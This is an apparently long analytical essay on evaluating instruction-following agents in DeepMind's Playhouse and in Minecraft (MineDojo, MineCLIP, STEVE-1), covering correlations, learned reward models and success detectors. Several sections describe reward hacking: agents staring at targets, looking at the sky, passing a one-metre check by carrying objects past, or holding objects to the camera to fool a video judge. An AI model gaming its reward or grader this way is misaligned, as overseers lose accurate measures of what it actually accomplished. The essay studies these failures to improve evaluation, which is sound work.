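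The p-values in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* imply that it compared about 19 agents. I estimated 95% intervals for that sample size with Fisher's z-transform, a standard approximation that *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) applies to rankings of AI agents. The correlation with live performance is roughly 0.56 to 0.92 for the suite and 0.26 to 0.85 for the scripted tasks. The suite is probably the better guide to live performance, but 19 agents are too few to tell how much better.

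A bigger worry is that a few very weak agents can produce much of a high correlation, since any sensible test will put them at the bottom. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that one automatic measure of machine translation had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 once they removed two outliers. They used Pearson's correlation, which is more sensitive to outliers than Spearman's, but using Spearman's doesn't remove the problem. Suppose that 4 of the 19 Playhouse agents were very weak and both tests put them at the bottom in the same order. An overall correlation of 0.81 would then mean a correlation of only 0.61 among the other 15.

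Close scores are also a problem in text summarisation. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that published improvements averaged about half a point on ROUGE, a common automatic measure of summary quality. When two systems differed by less than that, ROUGE had almost no correlation with how people ranked them. In *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), however, which tests an automatic method for grading written reports, the correlation rose for most versions of the method when the comparison included only each team's preferred system. Recomputing the Playhouse correlation without the weakest agents would show whether it falls or rises.

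The figure of 0.81 could also be too low, both because live setters adapt their requests to the agent and because human scores are noisy. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that this noise keeps even a perfect measure from reaching a correlation of 1.

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so the 20-point gap between the human score here and the live one would not change it if every agent's score dropped in the same way. The overall correlation can also be strong when the score for a single agent is badly wrong. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) examined an automatic judge of search results. The judge's rankings of 75 systems agreed closely with people's, but it scored one system 0.81 where people gave it 0.63.

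Agreement between the suite and live evaluation is even weaker evidence about intended success, because both rely on a person's impression of what the agent did and can therefore share errors. For example, the setter and the annotator may both pass an agent that touches the correct candle but knocks a cup off the shelf behind it, and their shared verdict will count as agreement in the correlation.

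The correlation also applies only to the agents that the team compared. A measure that ranks one set of agents reasonably well can fail on agents trained to satisfy it, as happened with the agents trained on scripted checks. A human annotator is harder to exploit than a one-metre rule, but an agent trained on annotators' marks could still learn only to look successful on video.

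## Learned judges in the Playhouse: reward models and success detectors

In November 2022, the Playhouse team reported using human marks to train agents as well as to test them. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people watched recorded sessions and marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. The team trained a reward model on those marks, then trained agents to earn high scores from it.

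### From marks to a reward model

The guidelines for raters use the instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom" as an example. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each earn a positive mark. Picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking objects over earns a negative one. A relevant clarifying question counts as positive.

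Raters made about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 episodes, or 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater. The recordings included pairs of people, people with agents, and sessions in which a second person took over the agent's body when the agent was failing. These takeovers gave the model examples of mistakes followed by corrections.

Researchers who train models on human preferences usually ask people which of two attempts is better. That works when both attempts start from the same situation, but two Playhouse sessions can differ in their rooms, requests and conversation. The team therefore compared different moments in the same session.

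The model computes a utility U(t), a single number for how well things are going, from all the images and dialogue up to time t. Training takes two moments from one episode, t₁ and a later t₂, and applies a penalty that depends on the marks between them:

- only positive marks: −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))
- only negative marks: −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂))
- no marks: C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))²

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in utility into a probability, and C sets how much the unmarked stretches count. The team skipped pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The first two lines are a Bradley–Terry model, which has been a standard way to infer hidden values from paired comparisons since 1952.

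Suppose the solver picks up the duck between t₁ and t₂, and a rater marks this as progress. If the model assigns utilities of 0.2 before and 1.7 after, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and the penalty is −ln 0.82, or 0.20. If the model reversed these utilities, σ(−1.5) would be 0.18 and the penalty 1.70. Training would correct the difference about four and a half times as strongly as in the first case.

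The penalties depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to every utility in an episode leaves them unchanged. The model therefore has no natural pass mark, and a researcher can't read a success rate from it directly.

The method also gives every mark equal weight, so picking up the duck counts as much as placing it on the shelf. The team warned that this could make agents short-sighted. For example, an agent may have to take apart a badly built tower before building the right one, but raters might mark each removed block as a step backwards.

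The model could also learn that picking things up is generally good, whatever the setter asked for. To prevent this, the team took about a third of the training episodes, swapped in either an instruction or a solver's reply from a different episode, and used the results as examples of wrong behaviour.

### Training the agent

At each step, the agent's reward is the change in utility, U(t+1) − U(t). Over an episode, these changes add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. If picking up the duck adds 1.5 and dropping it subtracts 1.5, an agent gains almost nothing by repeatedly doing both. A reward of one point per pick-up, with no deduction for drops, would encourage the agent to keep dropping the duck and picking it up again.

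The team started with an agent trained by behavioural cloning, then applied reinforcement learning in recreated sessions, replaying the setter's actions while the agent acted freely. Throughout, the agent kept training on recordings of human play, and a small penalty discouraged it from changing the timing of its speech. Both measures kept its behaviour fairly close to what the reward model had seen.

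The agent's reward rose steadily during training, and by similar amounts on sessions it hadn't trained on, so it had learned more than how to handle particular sessions. But the reward model calculated the reward in both cases, so these results can't be used to check whether the reward model was accurate.

### What the independent tests found

On the scripted task of putting one object near another, cloning stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent also did better on the other five scripted tasks, although none of the scripted success checks had contributed to its reward.

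The team then built a harder suite of 162 scenes, drawn at random from sessions in which people tried to give an agent requests it would struggle with. The requests include "Lift the red color object which flies in the air in bedroom" and "Where is the ball in playroom which is not used for the tennis?" Under the same marking as the original suite, the agent with reinforcement learning scored significantly higher than the one trained by cloning alone and completed tasks faster.

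It also beat a cloned agent with 165 million parameters, more than twice its own 71 million, on both the scripted tasks and the suite. Learning from human marks therefore helped this agent more than doubling the size of its network would have.

With live partners, the agent succeeded in 89% of interactions, about 93% of the human rate, which implies that people succeeded about 96% of the time. MIA, the cloned agent used as the baseline, succeeded just over 70% of the time in separate sessions in 2021, so the difference of nearly 20 points is only a rough measure of the gain. In the 2022 comparison, the agent with reinforcement learning did significantly better than the agent trained by cloning alone. Setters often gave weaker agents easier requests, which would tend to shrink that lead.

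The harder scenes revealed at least one difference between agents that didn't show up in live sessions. The team trained some agents with its setter model instead of replayed setters. Live partners rated these agents about as highly as the others, and so did annotators using the older, easier scenes. But on the 162 hard scenes, they did significantly worse than the others.

For one type of request, building a tower, the team repeated the whole cycle. It collected 55,000 sessions with the cloned agent, trained a reward model and a new agent, then collected 66,000 more sessions with that agent and trained again. The success rates come from DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022):

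| Tower builder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cloning alone | 28% |
| After the first round of reinforcement learning | 57% |
| After the second round | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

The agent's lead over people is less impressive than it looks because the human players were not always trying. In the sample of 100 human failures on the original suite, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* found that the player had not attempted the task in 25 cases and had run out of time in 13. Expert players scored close to 100% on that suite. The tower results therefore show that the agent did better than an average participant, but it would probably do much worse than a careful one.

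### Agents trained on the scripted checks

The most informative comparison was with agents trained on the six scripted tasks themselves. These agents learned through the same combination of cloning and reinforcement learning, but their reward came from the hand-written checks instead of the learned model. They did well on the scripted tasks and poorly on the 162 scenes.

The earlier correlation of 0.64 between scripted scores and live judgment came from comparing agents that hadn't trained on the scripts, so it didn't show whether raising an agent's scripted score would make the agent more useful to people. This experiment tested that by raising the scripted score as far as training could and then giving the agent open instructions. An inaccurate reward model can't explain the poor result, because the agents received exactly the reward that the tests measured.

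The two scores could disagree. The position check passes an agent if the object comes within a metre of its target at any moment, so an agent can earn the reward by carrying a ball past the bed without ever putting it down, which a person who wanted the ball left by the bed would call a failure. The scripts also never reward arranging things, yet more than thirty of the 162 scenes call for a row, a shape or a tower.

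The team's explanation was that these agents presumably couldn't generalise to the variety of human requests. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the agents' reward and their practice instructions, which came from templates instead of people. To separate the two effects, the team could have trained another agent on the templates using the learned reward model. If that agent had also done poorly on the suite, the narrow range of instructions would be the main cause.

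Some of the scenes, such as "Lift boat in pantry" and "What is the color of rack?", closely resemble the scripted tasks. Scores on those scenes alone would help show whether unfamiliar wording was enough to make the agents fail.

The distinction between a narrow reward and a narrow set of instructions matters less when choosing a test, though, because the two usually occur together. A scripted check exists only for instructions that someone has anticipated.

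### Success as a yes-or-no question

The reward model measures progress, but a test must determine whether the agent succeeded. In 2023, Du and colleagues trained a model to do this by answering questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" They started with Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model from DeepMind, and trained its visual layers on human labels while leaving its language layers unchanged.

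The Playhouse data contained 546,887 trajectories, mostly attempts at the Standardised Test Suite, and covered only tasks that required movement. The researchers cut each trajectory into clips of about seven seconds and gave the model eight frames from each. The correct answer was "yes" if most raters judged that the task was done at the end of the clip. The model examined every clip in an episode and passed the episode if it answered "yes" for any of them.

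This rule makes false passes more likely in longer episodes. Suppose the model wrongly passes 5% of clips, independently of one another. A failed episode of three clips would pass 14% of the time, but a failed five-minute session, with more than 40 clips, would pass nearly 90% of the time. The Playhouse trajectories averaged fewer than three clips, so the reported accuracy is weak evidence of how well the model judges long sessions. The rule also doesn't account for anything the agent later undoes.

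Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with a model that DeepMind had designed for the test suite, and the table shows the balanced accuracy of both. An imperfect judge shrinks the measured difference between two agents by a constant factor. The last column shows how large a true gap of 10 points would appear with Flamingo as the judge.

| Test episodes | Bespoke model | Trained Flamingo | A 10-point gap as Flamingo scores it |
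|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, familiar agents | 80.6% | 83.4% | 6.7 points |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.4% | 85.0% | 7.0 points |
| New tasks, new agents | 49.9% | 59.3% | 1.9 points |

Without the extra training, Flamingo scored 50%, no better than guessing. Human annotators reached around 88%.

The middle row matches how a team would use a fixed test suite, where each new agent attempts the same scenes. A judge that scores 85% could do much of the marking with little loss of accuracy. But human raters supplied the answers treated as correct, so the judge will have learned any mistakes that most of them made.

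The bottom row is closer to what open-ended instructions require. The new tasks included arranging objects in a square when the training data had only arcs and triangles, and hitting a candle with a pillow when no training instruction used the word "hit". Flamingo did better than the bespoke model, which performed at chance, but it still wasn't accurate enough to be useful. With Flamingo as the judge, detecting a given difference between two agents would take roughly 29 times as many episodes as with a perfect judge.

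Flamingo generalized better to visual changes than to new tasks. When Du and colleagues tested it on a familiar task with a real robot arm but moved the camera, its accuracy fell by less than 10 points, while the bespoke models lost between 10 and 50.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes more often. A judge with 85% balanced accuracy could pass 95% of successes and 25% of failures, or 75% of successes and 5% of failures. If an agent succeeded 30% of the time, the first judge would report a success rate of 46% and the second 26%. The first judge would be much riskier to train with, because it would reward the agent for a quarter of its failures. Du and colleagues called for a thorough study of false passes and false fails before anyone used such a model to train agents.

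### What happens when an agent trains on its judge

A judge can be accurate on ordinary episodes and still be a poor training target. Suppose an agent asked to put a cactus left of the sofa succeeds on 60% of honest attempts, and the judge passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. The judge therefore passes 58% of honest attempts. If the agent can also hold the cactus close to the camera so that it only appears to be left of the sofa, and the judge passes this trick 95% of the time, the trick earns a higher average score than honest attempts.

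If the trick made up only one in 200 of the failures in the judge's test data, it would raise the measured rate of false passes from 10% to 10.4%, a change too small for anyone to notice. Reinforcement learning would still make the trick more common, because the judge passes it 95% of the time, compared with 58% for the agent's usual attempts. By the end of training, the agent's score could have risen from 58% to 95% while its true success rate fell from 60% to zero.

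This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people use it as a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes training on a learned reward as a distribution shift in which the agent's behaviour moves away from the examples on which the judge was accurate.

Experiments with language models show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against those. Continued optimisation eventually lowered the gold-standard score. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem in these experiments but did not eliminate it.

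The one test of this kind in the Playhouse was more encouraging. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents to find, lift and place objects using only rewards from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. An agent earned a reward when CLIP gave the goal a high enough probability compared with a set of other goals. The simulator also recorded whether the agent had actually succeeded, but the agent did not see this record.

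CLIP's score consistently differed from true success, but the two rose together. Baumli and colleagues never saw true success fall while CLIP's score kept climbing. They limited this finding to their training budget, and a longer run might have ended differently. They could check for such a fall only because the simulator could verify these simple tasks. It has no such check for "build a tower with white objects", so a person has to judge the result.

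The Playhouse team described its reward model as "local", meaning that its judgments are useful only for behaviour close to what raters have already marked. As the agent changes, people need to mark its new behaviour. The second round of tower building did this with 66,000 new sessions from an agent already trained on the first reward model. Any trick the agent had learned would have appeared in those sessions, where raters could mark it down.

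The team also kept people in the final evaluation because it considered their judgment of live interactions the "ultimate metric". Marking more videos would have been a weaker safeguard, because the suite's annotators and the raters who supplied the training marks both watched from the solver's viewpoint, so a cactus held up to the camera could fool both. A live setter stands somewhere else in the room and knows where the cactus was supposed to go. Compared with any video score, the 89% from live sessions is therefore better evidence that the agent had learned to do the tasks and not just to look successful.

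## MineDojo: similarity between video and text as a success test

The Playhouse reward model needed about 5.1 million human marks. Minecraft players have for years recorded narrated videos of their play, so researchers could try to build a judge from those instead. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on narrated YouTube videos to measure how well gameplay matches a sentence, and used it both to train agents and to decide whether they had succeeded.

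Minecraft is a video game set in a 3D world of blocks, which is generated anew for each game. Players dig up materials, craft tools, build, keep animals and fight monsters. The game has no fixed storyline and no score to maximise, so players choose their own goals. This makes it a good place to test open-ended instructions, but it also means that most of what players do has no built-in test of success.

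MineDojo adds more than 3,000 tasks to Minecraft, each with an instruction in English. For 1,581 programmatic tasks, such as "find material and craft a wooden sword" and "harvest wool from a sheep with shears and a sheep nearby", a script checks the game's state to determine success or failure. The other 1,560 tasks are creative and have no success criterion. Examples are "build a haunted house with zombie inside" and "race by riding a pig". The researchers wrote 216 of the creative tasks, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials, and generated 302 with the language model GPT-3.

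Some of the creative tasks require little creativity. "Find an ocean" is classed as creative because the simulator doesn't record where the oceans are, and searching the whole generated world for water would take too long. Others may be impossible to score. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists "Build a life-sized replica of your house in Minecraft" among the tasks that nobody can solve, and a judge would also need to know what the house looks like.

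### How MineCLIP compares a clip with a sentence

The model, MineCLIP, learned from 640,000 video clips, each paired with a passage from its transcript. To make the pairs, the researchers searched the transcripts of their YouTube collection for the names of Minecraft objects and creatures, took a short passage around each match, and extracted up to 16 seconds of the accompanying video.

One part of MineCLIP turns 16 frames of video into a list of 512 numbers, and another turns a text into a list of the same length. The similarity score is high when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Both parts started as OpenAI's CLIP, which does the same for single images.

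Training is contrastive, which means that the model learns by telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. For a clip v and its own transcript t, the penalty is

−ln ( e^(s(v, t)/λ) ÷ Σ e^(s(v, t′)/λ) ),

where s is the similarity score, the sum runs over every transcript t′ in the same training batch, and λ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The penalty is small when the clip's own transcript is much more similar to it than the others are. A second penalty does the same in the other direction, from transcript to clip.

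The training data doesn't label whether a player succeeded. A player who says "I'm going to shear this sheep" while walking up to it and a player who has just sheared one produce almost the same pair of video and text. The model learns what people talk about when a given scene is on screen, which is related to success but not the same as it.

Fan and colleagues built two versions. One averages the features of the 16 frames, which discards their order. The other uses an attention network, which can take order into account.

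### From similarity to reward

While an agent plays, MineCLIP compares its latest 16 frames with the instruction and with a list of other instructions. It converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. If P is the probability of the right instruction and N is the number of instructions on the list, the reward at that step is

max(P − 1/N, 0).

Subtracting 1/N makes the reward for a random guess zero. *RL-GPT* (2024), a later Minecraft project, compares the target instruction with 31 others, so N is 32 and 1/N is about 0.03. A probability of 0.43 would then give a reward of 0.40.

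The probability depends on the rest of the list as well as on the video. Suppose "dig a hole" gets 80%. If someone added "dig a pit" to the list and it was equally similar to the video, "dig a hole" would drop to 44%, although the agent had done nothing differently.

This reward also has a loophole. When the task was to find a static object, such as a nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), agents learned to stare at it from a distance, since every step with the portal in view earned a reward. For such tasks, Fan and colleagues instead rewarded the change in probability from one step to the next, so staring earned almost nothing after the first glimpse. The Playhouse team rewarded changes in utility in much the same way.

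But the second formula, which rewards changes in probability, failed on moving targets. Agents trained with it to hunt a cow never succeeded, while those trained with the first formula succeeded 84% of the time, as measured from the game's state. Agents trained on the raw probability, without the first formula's subtraction, also never succeeded. All three groups had the same judge, so how researchers turn a judge's output into a reward can matter as much as the judge.

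### From reward to verdict

To grade creative tasks, the researchers needed a yes or no for each episode. For each of four tasks, people supplied 100 successful and 100 failed trajectories. The researchers averaged MineCLIP's step rewards over each trajectory and split the 200 averages into a high group and a low group with K-means, a standard clustering method. They set a threshold halfway between the two group means and counted any trajectory with an average above it as a success.

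The following example uses invented values for "dig a hole". It has five windows per episode instead of hundreds, and it subtracts 0.03 from each probability. In episode A, the agent starts digging almost at once. In B, it wanders first, then digs an equally good hole. In C, it stands at the edge of a natural pit and looks in.

| Episode | Probability of "dig a hole" (invented) | Average reward | Threshold 0.31 | Threshold 0.50 |
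|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: digs early | 0.23, 0.63, 0.73, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.60 | Pass | Pass |
| B: digs late | 0.02, 0.03, 0.13, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.32 | Pass | Fail |
| C: looks into a pit | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 | 0.40 | Pass | Fail |

The lower threshold wrongly passes C, and the higher one wrongly fails B. No threshold classifies all three correctly, because C has a higher average than B. Averaging rewards an agent for how long it appears to be doing the task, but the instruction only required a hole.

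The clustering could produce either threshold, depending on which failures people happened to include. Suppose the successes average 0.60. If the labelled failures show agents walking around in a field and average 0.02, the midpoint is 0.31. If they are near misses that average 0.40, the midpoint is 0.50, which makes the test stricter.

Raising a threshold is still a reasonable way to reduce false passes. *VLAW* (2026), which describes a system for training robots, found that its vision-language judge passed too many failed attempts when it answered only yes or no. Accepting an attempt only when the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false passes among 40 hand-labelled trajectories. In the example above, though, any threshold high enough to reject C also rejects B.

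### Agreement with human labels

Fan and colleagues used F1 scores, shown here on a scale of 0 to 100, to report how well MineCLIP's classifications agreed with human labels. They also tested the original CLIP, which had no Minecraft training.

| Task | MineCLIP, attention | MineCLIP, averaging | Original CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a nether portal | 98.7 | 100.0 | 48.7 |
| Find an ocean | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
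| Dig a hole | 99.4 | 100.0 | 80.6 |
| Lay carpet | 97.4 | 98.4 | 54.1 |
| Build a farm | 78.7 | 73.4 | 62.5 |
| Build a fence | 91.4 | 83.1 | 24.5 |
| Build a house | 63.7 | 37.4 | 52.9 |
| Ride a minecart | 95.9 | 96.9 | 70.0 |
| Build a swimming pool | 85.0 | 94.7 | 71.7 |

The first four rows come from the 200 labelled trajectories per task. Half of them were successes, so a judge that passed everything would score 67. MineCLIP's lowest score in these rows was 97.4, for carpets, which corresponds to about five mistakes in 200.

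However, these four tests seem to have been easy. The original CLIP scored 98.4 on finding an ocean, probably because Minecraft's water looks enough like real water, as Fan and colleagues suggest. A judge can do well on that task by checking for a lot of water on the screen.

The averaging version's results support the same conclusion. Neither the order of frames within a window nor the order of the windows affects its final score, so a recording of an agent digging a hole would get the same score if it were played backwards and showed the hole filling up. Its judgements still matched people's on all 200 hole-digging trajectories. The labelled failures can't have included many cases in which the order of events mattered, such as an agent laying a carpet and then removing it.

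The five harder tasks used a different test. People labelled 50 YouTube segments for each task, and MineCLIP had to distinguish these from a negative set. The scores are lower and less even, and the highest is 63.7, for houses. It is hard to say how good that is without knowing the size of the negative set. Marking every clip as a success would score 67, beating MineCLIP, if the negative set also had 50 clips, but only 33 if it had 200.

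### Telling clips apart and judging failed attempts

An agent that fails to build a fence around sheep will probably leave a gap that lets them out. Its video still shows grass, sheep, wooden posts and a player placing them, just like a video of a success, so the judge has to detect the gap to reject the attempt. A YouTube clip from a negative set may contain none of these things, in which case recognising the subject is enough to reject it.

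I therefore don't think we can learn much from the harder tests about how well MineCLIP would judge agents building farms or houses. A low score would count against it, since a model that can't recognise a house being built is unlikely to recognise a badly built one, but a high score would only show that it meets the first requirement of recognising what is being built.

The videos also look different because YouTube players move the camera fairly smoothly, while agents in training jerk it around. Fan and colleagues found that the jerky movement made MineCLIP's rewards much worse, so they added a penalty for jerky actions to the agents' training. Accuracy on human footage may therefore not carry over to an agent's footage, even when the human and the agent do the same thing.

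Window length also differs. MineCLIP's training frames were spread over a clip of several seconds. If an agent receives one frame per step at Minecraft's normal rate of 20 steps a second, its latest 16 frames cover only 0.8 seconds, which is too short to show a house being built.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested the distinction directly, though on other games and with models similar to MineCLIP. They spoiled trajectories that matched their instructions, for example by cutting off the second half of a two-part task or swapping the order of the parts. The similarity scores stayed high even though the trajectories no longer followed the instructions. Including similar spoiled examples in the models' training did not solve the problem.

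In Crafter, a 2D game modelled on Minecraft, one of these models was right 98% of the time when it marked an attempt in a test set as a success. But an agent trained with its rewards scored 9.4, while one trained without them scored 16.8. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the model marking failed attempts as successes in situations unlike the test set. Their fixed list of instructions may also have contributed, since they found that it hindered agents in Crafter, for instance because it had no instruction for when a zombie attacks.

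Zheng and colleagues had expert players pick the better of two Minecraft videos of the same task. Measured against the experts' picks, MineCLIP's choices had an average F1 of only 35, ranging from 73 for mining to 0 for exploration. This test is much closer to judging attempts, because both videos have the same subject.

Robotics researchers also struggle to find realistic failures. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, created failures from them by changing the instruction or ending the video early. But Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, warn that a judge may learn to recognise how such failures were made. Ordinary failures are less obvious, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole. Three quarters of the failures in their test occurred naturally. The best of 13 models reached 77% balanced accuracy,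 and the models tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous.

### When the same model trains and grades

Fan and colleagues used the attention version of MineCLIP to grade agents on the four simple creative tasks. Agents trained on that version's rewards passed 37% of the time on finding a portal, 33% on finding an ocean, 92% on digging a hole and 98% on laying carpet. MineCLIP was both the grader and the only source of reward on these tasks, whereas on programmatic tasks agents also received a reward from the game's own success check.

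In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) noted that MineCLIP's reward was similarly high whenever the target was in view. This gave an agent little reason to approach, so they trained an alternative model, CLIP4MC. *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise reports that MineCLIP's reward follows the distance to a target less closely than a reward designed around the target object does.

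CLIP4MC's training makes the similarity grow with the target's size on the screen. When the object named in the transcript looked small, the researchers sometimes swapped the matching clip for an unrelated one, more often the smaller it looked. On 5,000 steps of cow hunting, the correlation between reward and the cow's size was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for MineCLIP. Agents trained with CLIP4MC caught the cow 40% of the time, compared with 12% for those trained with MineCLIP. Success was determined from the game's state rather than from either model's output.

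There was no such check for "dig a hole". Jiang and colleagues trained one agent on CLIP4MC's reward and another on MineCLIP's, gave each an iron shovel, ran 100 episodes of 200 steps, and scored both with MineCLIP. The CLIP4MC agent had a lower average reward than the MineCLIP agent, but a much higher one than an agent acting at random.

Jiang and colleagues couldn't turn these averages into the success rate Fan and colleagues had used, because the MineDojo paper did not give its thresholds. Instead they plotted success rates for a range of thresholds, and both agents' rates changed with the threshold. At thresholds where the MineCLIP agent succeeded about 90% of the time, close to the 92% in the original paper, the CLIP4MC agent did only slightly worse. They inferred that their CLIP4MC agent would probably have had a high success rate too.

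That inference is plausible, but the scores can't establish which agent digs better holes. The CLIP4MC agent may dig worse ones, or it may dig equally good ones while pointing the camera somewhere that MineCLIP scores lower, since it never trained on MineCLIP's rewards. I expect the gap would shrink or reverse with CLIP4MC as the grader. Grading an agent with the same model that rewarded it in training gives that agent an advantage over one trained on anything else, and any error in the model that the agent has learned to exploit raises its grade as well as its reward.

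As with the Playhouse reward model, agreement on older episodes isn't enough, and people would also have to watch the trained agent's own episodes. For hole digging, watching 100 episodes of 200 steps each would take only about 17 minutes at normal game speed.

Jiang and colleagues used MineCLIP's reward to train agents on one of the programmatic tasks, hunting a chicken. The agents tended to keep looking at the sky, apparently because MineCLIP rewarded it, and a check of the game's state showed that they never caught a chicken. If MineCLIP had been the only grader, they might well have passed.

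## STEVE-1: item counts and distance to a goal video

Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP to reward and grade agents. A year later, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) at the University of Toronto also used it to specify the goal. *STEVE-1* describes their Minecraft agent, whose goal is always a MineCLIP embedding, the list of numbers MineCLIP computes from a short video clip. The agent has learned to act so that its screen comes to resemble the goal.

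### From a sentence to key presses

STEVE-1 starts from VPT, a model that OpenAI trained on 70,000 hours of Minecraft video to predict players' actions. VPT plays the game without instructions.

To add goals, the researchers relabelled recorded play in hindsight. They picked a moment up to 200 steps (10 seconds) ahead and used its embedding as the goal for the steps leading up to it. If the player was breaking a tree trunk at that moment, the preceding steps became an example of how to reach a tree and break it. The model learned by behavioural cloning to predict the player's actions given the goal. The procedure needed no written descriptions of what the players were trying to do, and it cost about $60 in computing.

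A second model turns a sentence into an embedding like those of the videos. It learned from 2,000 hand-labelled clips and 50,000 pairs of texts and clips that the researchers matched automatically with MineCLIP. A user can also supply a video clip as the goal instead of a sentence.

Even with a goal, the agent often played just as VPT would. The researchers' remedy, borrowed from image generators, runs the network with and without the goal at each step and exaggerates the difference:

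guided score = (1 + λ) × score with the goal − λ × score without it.

The scores are logits, the raw numbers the network computes for each action before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the agent can either hit the block in front of it or walk on, and the goal raises the probability of hitting from 20% to 30%. Guidance with λ = 6 raises it further, to 92%. In tests with video goals, guidance increased the amount of dirt collected by a factor of 7.5 and the amount of wood by a factor of 15.

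### Counting what the agent picks up

The scripted score comes from the game's state during a 2.5-minute episode. For logs, seeds and dirt, it is the largest number the agent held at any moment. For exploration, it is the greatest horizontal distance from the starting point. The researchers ran ten episodes for each instruction and compared the averages with those of two versions of VPT, one without instructions and one that OpenAI had trained to take text.

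| Measure | Gain over VPT without instructions | Gain over VPT with text |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 times | 3.3 times |
| Wood | 4.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Seeds | 22 times | 8.1 times |
| Distance | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |

The results for VPT with text come from OpenAI's earlier tests, in which episodes lasted twice as long, so the last column probably understates STEVE-1's advantage.

The 75-fold gain in dirt is so large partly because VPT collects very little of it. STEVE-1's best average with a text prompt was 26.7 blocks, which puts VPT's average at about a third of a block. VPT collects wood anyway, so the gain there is much smaller, even though chopping down a tree is harder than collecting dirt. STEVE-1's researchers also trained an agent from scratch instead of starting from VPT, and it could collect dirt fairly well but couldn't find and chop down trees.

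Comparing prompts gives better evidence that the instruction matters, because the agent stays the same. The following averages all measure dirt, regardless of the prompt.

| Prompt | Dirt collected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| Five phrases strung together, including "get dirt", "dig hole" and "gather a ton of dirt" | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

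The agent collected 13 times as much dirt when prompted with "get dirt" as with "break a flower", so the prompt clearly changed what it did. It could still dig holes and collect dirt on request after Lifshitz and colleagues retrained the text model without any instruction containing "dirt" or "dig".

It is less clear that 26.7 blocks is a better response to "get dirt" than 9.2. Someone who wants to plug a gap in a wall may need three blocks, so an agent that collects nine has done what they asked, and continuing to 27 wastes their time and perhaps digs up ground they wanted to keep. Ranking agents by count treats "get dirt" as "get as much dirt as you can", which is a possible reading but probably not the usual one.

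The longer prompt asks for "a ton of dirt", so the agent may have followed both prompts correctly. Or the agent may have ignored the quantity, and the string of digging words may have produced an embedding closer to videos of digging. A prompt such as "get three blocks of dirt" would help to distinguish these explanations, but if the score rises with every block, an agent that correctly stops at three would score lower than one that keeps collecting.

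Wording also affects comparisons between agents. The researchers wrote the longer prompts by stringing together related terms, as users of image generators do. A person who types "get dirt" will get the lower count, 9.2. If only one agent's developers search for good wording, that agent can score almost three times higher without being any more capable.

Recording the largest number held avoids penalising an agent for building with its dirt. But an agent that collects 20 blocks and throws them away scores 20, while one that twice collects 10 and builds with them scores only 10. The average across episodes also doesn't show how often the agent succeeded. If the request was for at least five blocks, an average of nine could come from ten episodes with nine blocks each, which would all be successes, or from five episodes with 18 and five with none, which would be a success rate of 50%.

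Travel distance is the weakest of the four measures. Lifshitz and colleagues suspected that the task was easy because VPT runs around and explores by default. Distance didn't improve significantly after the first 20 million frames of training, and guidance increased it by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 23 for seeds. It is also a rather crude measure of exploration, since an agent that runs in a straight line scores higher than one that carefully searches a nearby valley.

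Researchers can reduce the credit an agent gets for default behaviour by giving it little time to act. *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes a version of STEVE-1 for Crafter, a 2D game modelled on Minecraft. The agent began each test with the materials it needed, such as three wood and one stone for a stone sword, and had only ten steps to finish. An agent that wandered would usually run out of time. The Crafter version consistently outperformed an agent without instructions in these tests.

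### The closest moment in an episode

Item counts can't measure "look at the sky" or "go swimming". For these, the researchers compared the goal's embedding g with the embedding zₜ of every 16-frame window in the episode and kept the smallest distance:

distance = minimum over t of (1 − cos(g, zₜ)),

where the cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. A lower distance is better.

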